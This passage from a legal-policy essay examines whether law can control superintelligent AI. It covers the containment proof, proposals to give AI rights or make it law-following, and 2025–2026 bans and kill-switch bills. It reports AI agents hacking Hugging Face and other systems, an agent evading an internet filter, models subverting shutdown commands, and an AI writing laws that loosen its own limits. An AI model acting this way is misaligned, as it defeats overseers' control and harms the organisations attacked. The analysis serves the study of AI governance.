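The example supports a weaker conclusion, because the car that pulls onto the hard shoulder gives the passenger a good deal of both. Yampolskiy would answer that this is not enough, since with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a system with a 1% chance of causing extinction is much safer than one with a 20% chance, even if nobody should build either.

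Yampolskiy also concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control such a system could control easier ones too. But a failure to control the hardest system would not show that easier ones are uncontrollable. Yampolskiy accepts that programmers can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. A law could try to keep developers within those cases, for instance by forbidding systems that rewrite themselves.

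One of the proofs he quotes is about people tampering with an AI. Even if a developer built an AI and proved it safe, somebody else could copy the program, remove the safeguards and spread the result too widely to recall. A safe design therefore protects no one if others can alter it. This is a good reason to guard the program and punish tampering, which are ordinary tasks for the law.

### The containment proof

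In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a more precise result in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. It builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another program that gets a prediction about itself and then does the opposite.

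The proof extends this to harm:

1. Suppose there were a perfect checker, a program that could say of any other program whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T whose halting is in question, and run it in a simulation where it can do no damage.
3. Write a new program that first runs T and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise it does not.
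5. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since this would work for every T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect checker.

A perfect containment system would need a checker that can tell whether any given program is harmful, because it has to block every harmful program and let the harmless ones run. By a related argument, no program can decide in every case whether another program is superintelligent.

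The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on how intelligent the program is. The new program in step 3 could be very simple, so the same result applies to the software in a car's brakes. Engineers can still prove properties of particular programs. In 2009, a team in Australia proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, do what their specification requires. The team had designed seL4 to make such a proof possible.

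A regulator could do without a checker that is right about every program by approving only systems whose developers can prove them safe and rejecting all others, including many harmless ones. Alfonseca's theorem allows this because it rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong.

The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer must eventually stop or repeat itself, so in principle a checker could wait to see which happens. This is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

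Proving a powerful AI safe would still be extremely hard. The seL4 team had an exact specification, but nobody has a formal definition of "harms people". In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified some properties of neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers, while a large language model has millions. These obstacles, rather than the halting problem, may prevent developers from verifying a superintelligence for a long time.

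### Trading with a misaligned AI

Salib and Goldstein assume that a misaligned AI already exists and ask what legal rules would give it and humanity a reason to leave each other alone. The AI they consider has "moderate power", with roughly human abilities, and might defeat humanity but could not be sure of winning. The table gives the payoffs for the AI and humanity, in that order, under three sets of rules.

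| | Both attack | Only the AI attacks | Only humans attack or exploit | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no rights | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |
| AI has basic protection, such as a right not to be deleted | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 | 1,500 and 3,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 |
| AI can make contracts, and the two sides keep trading | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

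Under present law an AI is property, and its owner may delete it. If people leave the AI alone, its payoff is 5,000 for attacking and 3,000 for keeping the peace. If people attack it, its payoff is 1,000 for fighting back and nothing for keeping the peace. Attacking is the better choice in both cases. People face the same payoffs, so in this prisoner's dilemma both sides attack and each ends up with 1,000.

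A law that protects an AI from deletion but still lets people make it work for them can produce a kind of peace. In one example, the AI obeys because its payoff is 1,500 for obeying and 1,000 for rebelling. But this peace requires a combined payoff of more than 4,000, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, no division satisfies both. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise of protection, because people give something up with each concession.

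Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI to have some of the rights companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Courts could enforce smaller bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In the model, an honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and cheating gives each only 2 once courts award damages. After 1,667 honest trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

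The model ignores the possibility that trade breaks down or that either side cares less about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just require more trades, but that is not always true. If each trade has a probability *d* of being the last, the expected total is

3 ÷ *d*,

which is above 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. At 0.1% the total is 3,000, and a surprise attack pays better. With one trade a day, peace could survive a risk of nearly 20% a year that trade breaks down. With one trade a month, it could survive a risk of only about 0.7%.

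Two sides can end up in a war that neither wants, even when trade between them is valuable. A side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17%. Law might help by giving each side a clearer idea of what the other will do.

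Historical evidence that trade promotes peace is encouraging but limited. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. However, Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. These cases also involved humans, who could not copy themselves or quickly become much cleverer than their partners.

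### Whether people would have anything to sell

The trading argument fails once people have nothing the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage would delay this. They imagine a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that wanted to use its limited chips to find prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers, even though it could do the job better itself.

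Whether law can bind an AI smarter than its enforcers depends on what the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy and land. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take it and let people starve. A hectare of wheat feeds roughly 15 people. Solar panels on the same hectare could supply about 100 kilowatts on average, enough for about 100 H100 chips. The AI would leave the wheat alone only if those 15 people were worth more to it than the chips, or if taking the land was too risky.

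Something similar happened to working horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the price of its feed. Unlike horses, people own land and machines and could live on the income, but only while the AI respected their property rights.

The gains from trade could also shrink as the AI improved. If each trade brought the AI 0.03 instead of 3, it would need about 167,000 trades to match a successful attack, and a more powerful AI would be more likely to succeed if it attacked. The proposal is therefore much more promising for AI of roughly human ability than for a superintelligence. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI any right to improve itself, to reproduce or to keep its activities private, partly to stop it from becoming so much more capable than humans. But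 somebody would have to enforce those limits against an AI that tried to break them.

Kolt also objects that companies have used their legal rights to influence the law in their own favour, sometimes at the public's expense, and that AI systems with similar rights might do the same.

### AI that follows the law

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in the *Fordham Law Review* that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them not to. They contrast this "law-following AI" with "AI henchmen", which would commit crimes that could benefit their users. The proposal would place legal duties on the agents themselves without necessarily giving them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues are especially concerned about agents that do government work.

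The proposal relies on training rather than threats, and is closer to Hart's view of law than to Austin's. It also spares developers from settling every moral question, because legislatures and courts have already written many rules. Kolt reports that researchers are testing whether agents trade on inside information or mislead customers, and that simply telling an agent to obey the law sometimes improves its conduct.

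A superintelligence might pass such tests and break the law where nobody could detect it. Even one that kept to the letter of the law could cause great harm. Kolt cites Bruce Schneier's example of an AI with the goal of "maximum profit legally", which might find loopholes too complicated for people to notice. Kolt adds that legislators did not write existing law with such systems in mind. Billions of AI agents might also make rapid small decisions that are each harmless and lawful but do great damage together.

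Many legal rules depend on what a "reasonable person" would do or whether someone had a "guilty mind". Kolt describes one way around this, designing agents to avoid anything that would be illegal if a human did it. That would cover ordinary crimes such as fraud, but not harms that only machines can cause.

The proposal sets a goal for developers but doesn't explain how to reach it. A developer who could reliably make a superintelligence follow the spirit of the law would already have solved much of the alignment problem. Law-following is a more practical aim for today's weaker agents, because people can still inspect their work and switch them off.

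### Who would make the law

Kolt points out that AI would use and make law as well as being subject to it. He describes a start-up whose founder leaves the work to AI agents. An agent might break a website's terms while collecting data. It might also buy data under a contract and try to sue the supplier for failing to deliver. AI already helps to make law. A Brazilian city used it to draft a law in 2023, and some American judges have used it in preparing their opinions.

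An AI that helps write the laws it must obey has a conflict of interest. If it drafts the rules for cryptocurrency, for example, it could loosen those that restrict its own transactions and then follow the law perfectly. Kolt sees an early sign of this in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which lists several Claude models among its authors. He suggests that governments could require such documents to put obedience to the law above other instructions, but that would achieve little if the AI also controlled the law.

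People might also lose the ability to take part, even if every institution formally remained in place. AI could change rules faster than anyone could learn them, or justify them with reasoning that no human could follow. It could detect and punish every minor offence, which would leave little room for civil disobedience and might silence people before they could challenge an unjust law in court.

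Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, asks whether human law would remain sovereign. Licences, liability and punishment all require a state that can enforce them, and a superintelligence might foresee every attempt at enforcement or manipulate the officials in charge. The danger would come from an AI that combined greater intelligence with money, control of machines, or many people and copies of itself working for it. Intelligence alone would not be enough, since governments have always ruled people cleverer than their ministers because a state is far stronger than any one citizen.

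States can make almost anything a legal person, and have done so with companies and a New Zealand river. Chesterman thinks they should not yet do so with AI. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could blame the car, and an injured pedestrian would have to sue a machine that owned nothing. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI could own property and pay damages, but its maker could still blame it.

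The options Chesterman lists include reserving legal personality for humans and their institutions, making it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines, and letting AI act for a person but never in its own name. People would have to choose among them early. He worries that by the time a machine has a serious claim to legal recognition, humanity may no longer "control the pen".

### Harms without a wrongdoer

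Even courts that kept their power might face harms that they could not classify as legal or illegal. Veitch calls this "a-legality". When a company copies songs from the internet to train a model, a court can decide whether the copying was legal. But when the trained system later makes a harmful decision that nobody programmed, there may be no person whose conduct the court can judge. The system itself cannot commit an offence because it has no legal personality.

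Lawmakers have closed similar gaps before. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful. Chesterman notes that the law already treats a trading program's errors as those of the person or firm that uses it. Legislators could extend this rule to make a developer or user legally responsible for everything an AI agent does.

Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. Such an agent can hold its own digital money, and there may be no owner for a court to summon and no single machine for the police to seize. But someone has to write and launch it, usually within reach of some country's law. Veitch describes this sequence as "legal first, a-legal later", and legislators who take him seriously should act during the legal stage.

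### If control is impossible

If Yampolskiy is right that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, people could not rely on court orders or off switches and would have no dependable way to correct a mistake. Catastrophe would still not be certain, since an AI beyond human control might treat people well, and Yampolskiy himself says that losing control does not necessarily mean an existential risk.

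If people could do little to make a superintelligence safe, they would have to reduce the chance that anyone builds one. The engineers and chip factories would be as easy to regulate as before. Yampolskiy quotes Paul Christiano, who thinks that a proof that alignment is impossible could even help countries and companies to coordinate, because no one wants to build an unaligned AI. Such a proof would also turn some milder rules into bans. If a regulator required developers to prove they could control a superintelligence, and none could, nobody could lawfully build one.

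Even if smarter-than-human AI cannot be controlled, regulation is futile only if people also cannot prevent or delay its creation. Whether they can depends on chips, inspectors and rival states, and the halting problem has no bearing on it.

Rules that apply before a superintelligence is created would need a wide safety margin, because no test is certain to recognise one in time. Even with present systems, control after the fact can come too late, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

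## What laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 do about loss of control

In December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force on the most capable AI systems, and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027. These laws mainly require developers to examine their own systems and report what they find. American and British lawmakers had proposed banning superintelligence, but neither country had done so.

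| Rule | Who must do what | When it acts | Maximum penalty | Could it stop a dangerous system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP) must test them, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents | Mostly before release and after incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, through a recall, but usually only after release |
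| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Before release, and within 15 days of discovering an incident | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers have much the same duties | From January 2027; within 72 hours of an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
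| White House accord | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whenever the companies carry out their promises | None | Only if a company chooses to stop |

### Reporting a danger and stopping it

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to restrict or recall the model. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. The Commission has begun by requesting information from more than 30 AI companies, Forkast reports.

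A European recall would leave the developer free to run the model elsewhere, and it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines apply the safety duties from the start of training, but a laboratory that built a powerful system only for its own use might fall outside the Act.

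SB 53 covers that situation better in one respect, because large developers must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the officials who read a summary cannot halt the model it describes. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, because loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

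California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before the act could take effect, and the final text omits this prohibition, which was the only rule in the act that could have stopped a release.

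Another Californian proposal, SB 813, relies on incentives. In the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI systems, and a developer with a certificate would have a defence if sued over an injury. This could encourage better testing to prevent ordinary accidents but, like liability itself, would do little directly to prevent extinction.

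President Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A June 2026 executive order had already created a voluntary process for developers to show models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

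None of these American measures can stop a dangerous system, but disclosure can lead a company to suspend risky work. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and it later suspended some of its tests. OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, and other news came out slowly. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that Australia's prime minister said in late September that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health website in June. A strict duty to report such incidents would give other laboratories an earlier reason to check their own systems.

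### Defining superintelligence

The campaign to ban superintelligence became prominent in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

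ControlAI, a non-profit run by Andrea Miotti, drafts bans and looks for legislators to introduce them. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced its British bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI has also shown a draft to members of both parties in the US Congress, where Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled a bill of their own on September 23.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What an official would have to decide |
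|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Whether any person is still better at any important task |
| Sanders and Casar, first summary | AI that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; or AI able to disempower humanity | How broad the range must be, and what an easy modification is |
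| Sanders and Casar, later summary | AI that "exceeds" humans across most domains, or is able to destroy or disempower humanity | Which domains to count, and which humans to compare |
| Sobel's bill | AI that can seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get round the state's authorities | How much disruption amounts to serious damage |
| ControlAI's case for its American draft | Swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control | Whether control has become impossible |

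The October statement has the clearest definition, but it is also the hardest to apply in time, because an official who waited for a system to outperform everyone at nearly everything might be too late to act.

Sanders and Casar's first definition, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had the opposite fault. It required a system only to match human performance across many tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. They announced the bill on September 3, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. On his account, the bill might have banned a product already on sale.

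By September 23, the sponsors had narrowed the definition to an AI that exceeds humans "across most domains", according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This definition doesn't specify which humans. If a system beats the average adult in 90 of 100 fields but the best specialist in only 20, it is a superintelligence only when compared with the average adult. A court's choice of comparison could therefore decide whether a developer faces 20 years in prison.

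*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, objects that AI already in use has the banned traits by the sponsors' own account. The narrower definition partly answers this. But the bill also covers dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, and models subverted shutdown commands in Palisade's 2025 tests. The sponsors could consistently reply that such systems should be illegal until someone removes the ability, but then the bill would restrict present AI as well as ban future superintelligence.

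### What the American bills would do

The ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would be permanent. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need its approval to deploy their systems. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

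These powers could stop a dangerous system during development if the department recognised it or the developer was honest about it. The pause has an advantage because officials can enforce it by deciding only what counts as "advanced", without judging whether a system is superintelligent. An earlier bill, S. 2938, sets that threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. Its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, but officials could identify the models that needed testing without applying it.

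Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human input, Common Dreams reports in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a separate bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. A ban on self-improvement is easier to apply than a test of whether a machine could overthrow the government, because inspectors can look at how a laboratory does its research. But it is hard to decide how much human input is enough, because researchers at some companies already use AI to write most of their code.

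The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. This does not show that the ban would fail if enacted.

### How the British bill would work

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state and does not mention intelligence, which avoids having to choose which humans to compare with the machine. In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft on which it is based, the relevant authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

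The definition may also cover ordinary hacking tools, because it does not require the system to act on its own. In November 2026, a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some services offline, and the government believes the attackers used AI. The department is part of the government, so a prosecutor could argue that an AI system able to disable it had made a relevant authority ineffective. The defence would reply that disrupting benefit payments is not serious damage to national security. A court might agree, but the draft gives courts little guidance on this point.

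Most of the enforcement would depend on three kinds of "precursor", which officials could identify before a superintelligence existed:

- resources, which must include computing power
- skills, which must include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology
- accelerants, which must include automated AI research

Companies that supplied a large share of Britain's computing power would have to record who used it and for what purpose. AI developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering their training data, against improving the listed skills. Automating AI research would be a crime even if nobody intended to build a superintelligence.

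An individual convicted of developing superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

The home secretary could also act without a conviction. A suspension notice could halt work that the home secretary reasonably believed was unlawful and might contribute to superintelligence. An emergency direction could restrict a system whose capabilities threatened national security, even if its developer had broken no rule. The direction would last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

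This largely answers McGinnis's complaint that regulators cannot tell which research is dangerous, because it gives them particular abilities to look for. But a precursor skill can also be useful. Anthropic's Mythos found hundreds of flaws in Firefox that Mozilla then fixed, and a model better at finding flaws is usually better at exploiting them. Under the draft, a meaningful improvement in a model's hacking skill would create a presumption that its developer had run a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person would have acted differently.

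The ban on automated research has a loophole. An AI system does not act with "material autonomy" if a person has approved its aims and methods before each important stage. "Nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count when officials assess precursor skills, but the draft has no such provision for research. A company might therefore comply by having an employee approve plans that an AI wrote and the employee barely understood.

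The offences cover people who do or direct the work, but only if a substantial part of it takes place in Britain. That could include work at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but it excludes most American and Chinese work. The draft would therefore also require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject. The MIRI draft agreement tries to solve the problems of getting other countries to agree and checking that they comply.

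More than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Ministers were considering narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for November 13. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged this one unlikely to get much further.

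### Emergency powers

A government can also wait until a system misbehaves and then order someone to switch it off. In the United States, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would let the government intervene quickly when an AI system goes rogue, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Sobel proposed a similar power in an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill. The amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", as quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A court might read this as requiring all three conditions, which would make the definition narrower than the one in Sobel's own bill.

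The British government rejected the amendment. Britain could use such a switch to shut down a data centre on its own territory without international agreement, so Mondaq's claim that the switch can only work with such agreement is too strong. But Britain could not shut down a copy of the AI running abroad. The person giving the order would also have to know which system to stop, and OpenAI did not work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

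A House of Commons committee proposed broader powers on November 18. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British law. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, forbid a release and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Unlike a European recall, these powers would clearly cover accidents during testing. They would not require a definition of superintelligence, although ministers would have to decide which risks are unacceptable.

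Burnham moved closer to this view on November 30, when he told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles, including human control of AI and independent checks on developers. These are goals for an international agreement, and the announcement included no British law to enforce them.

### Talks between governments

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes earlier efforts at the United Nations. On September 21, 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Sam Altman and Dario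 Amodei then asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards.

President Trump told the same General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", Global News reports. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said, according to Common Dreams. He had also told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, so he may use the word in speeches to mean any AI. This could cause confusion if Congress banned superintelligence.

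For the same reason, the name of the US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" reveals less than it seems to. On September 25, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the American government announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China calls the talks an AI dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

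Neither country agreed to any limits. But an incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other, and regular meetings would give officials a place to negotiate if both later wanted limits. A treaty is unlikely while Trump remains hostile to international control. His hostility is weaker evidence for McGinnis's claim that rivals will never stop, because leaders and their opinions change.

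### When development did stop

American officials reportedly restricted two of Anthropic's most capable models in 2026 without any new law. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Representative Ted Lieu's office, quotes him as saying that the Commerce Department used export-control powers to limit access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. This is a brief account from a politician who wants stronger powers, so it is weak evidence of what the department ordered.

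Export controls govern who may receive a technology, including foreigners inside the United States, and deliberately breaking them can bring up to 20 years in prison. They can therefore interrupt a release very effectively, but they are not designed to stop an American company from training a model and using it domestically. Any complete halt to Anthropic's Fable line must have been short, because the company published its safety report on Fable 5 on June 9 and released Fable 5.1 on September 1.

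OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, it suspended part of its latest models' training for two weeks, as it announced on August 18. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

Another pause began in September after an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access on September 20 and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved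 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

Anthropic paused less of its work after finding the three break-ins by its own models. It halted hacking tests run by outside partners and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, the company had weakened its general promise to pause. Under the revised policy, it would stop for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

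These cases refute the claim that nobody can slow down. Two leading companies stopped valuable work within weeks of discovering a problem, and OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. They did so while competing with each other and with China, and no law required it.

A weaker version of McGinnis's claim about rivals still holds, because OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it paused. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, during OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI's first pause lasted only two weeks, which would use up about a thirteenth of the American lead if the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate. A pause of several years would be a much harder test, and no leading company has tried one.

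In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he would support a longer pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing, and Amodei said something similar in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such promises do not commit the companies to anything until others pause too. If they are sincere, a law that bound every American developer would remove one reason for racing and leave the companies with only foreign rivals to worry about.

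## How constitutional analysis asks a different question

If Congress passed a law binding every American AI developer, one of them would probably challenge it in court. The judges would ask whether Congress had the power to pass the law and whether the law violated the developer's rights. They would not have to settle how likely AI is to kill everyone. Constitutional analysis is legal reasoning about what each public body may restrict or must protect, and how courts test such acts against rights. Lawyers have applied it to AI for years, mostly on behalf of people already affected by AI systems.

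### What constitutional lawyers usually ask about AI

In 2013, police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in a car used in a shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge read a report containing scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Loomis's scores were high, and the company that sells COMPAS keeps its formula secret.

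Loomis argued that the state had denied him due process, the fair procedure it owes people before taking away their liberty, because he could not check how the program calculated its scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2016, but ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing them must warn about the program's limits.

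COMPAS also raises a question of equality. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that in one Florida county, the program had rated 44.9% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not. The company that developed COMPAS replied that black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend.

Both claims can be true. Suppose that 60 of 100 defendants in group A reoffend and 30 of 100 in group B. In each group, the program flags two-thirds of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. It then flags 50 people in group A, including 10 of the 40 who do not reoffend, or 25%. In group B it flags 25 people, including 5 of the 70 who do not reoffend, or about 7%. A court would have to decide which kind of equality the constitution requires.

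In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped a Dutch government system that combined personal records to find likely welfare fraud. The main issue was privacy, and the court ruled against the system partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. Other lawyers ask whether an AI system's output is protected speech, or whether an agency that regulates AI has exceeded the powers its legislature gave it. In 2024, the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which makes it harder for an agency to stretch an old statute to cover AI.

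Constitutional rights mostly protect people from governments. Loomis could object because a judge had used the score, but he would have had no constitutional claim against a private employer who used it. For the same reason, a private company does not violate the American Constitution by training a dangerous model, however many people it endangers. But if the government stops the company, the company can claim that the government has violated its rights.

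### Loomis and superintelligence compared

The table compares Loomis's case with a hypothetical attempt to stop a company from training a model that might become a superintelligence.

| | The score used to sentence Loomis | Training a possible superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interest counts | One defendant's | Everyone's, including, on many views, that of people not yet born |
| Time horizon | A decision a judge has already made | A catastrophe that may be years away or never happen |
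| Standard of proof | Evidence that the procedure was unfair or the information inaccurate | An estimated probability, which people weigh against the size of the harm |
| Causation | One report, one judge and one sentence | Several companies, many later decisions and the behaviour of a machine that does not exist yet |
| Who may bring the claim | The defendant | In the United States, perhaps nobody who fears the catastrophe |
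| Remedy | A new sentencing hearing | An order to stop before it is too late |

Causation can be hard to prove even in the ordinary case. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which made it difficult for Loomis to show that the program had harmed him.

The standard of proof is probably the largest difference. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so a claimant who proved that superintelligence had a 10% chance of causing extinction would not meet that standard. People who worry about existential risk would answer that a 10% chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and that no regulator would let an airliner fly with those odds. Both approaches are sensible in their place. A court decides whether to use force against a particular party, so it needs good evidence that the party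 has done something wrong. A legislature can reduce a danger without first finding anyone at fault.

### The collider in American courts

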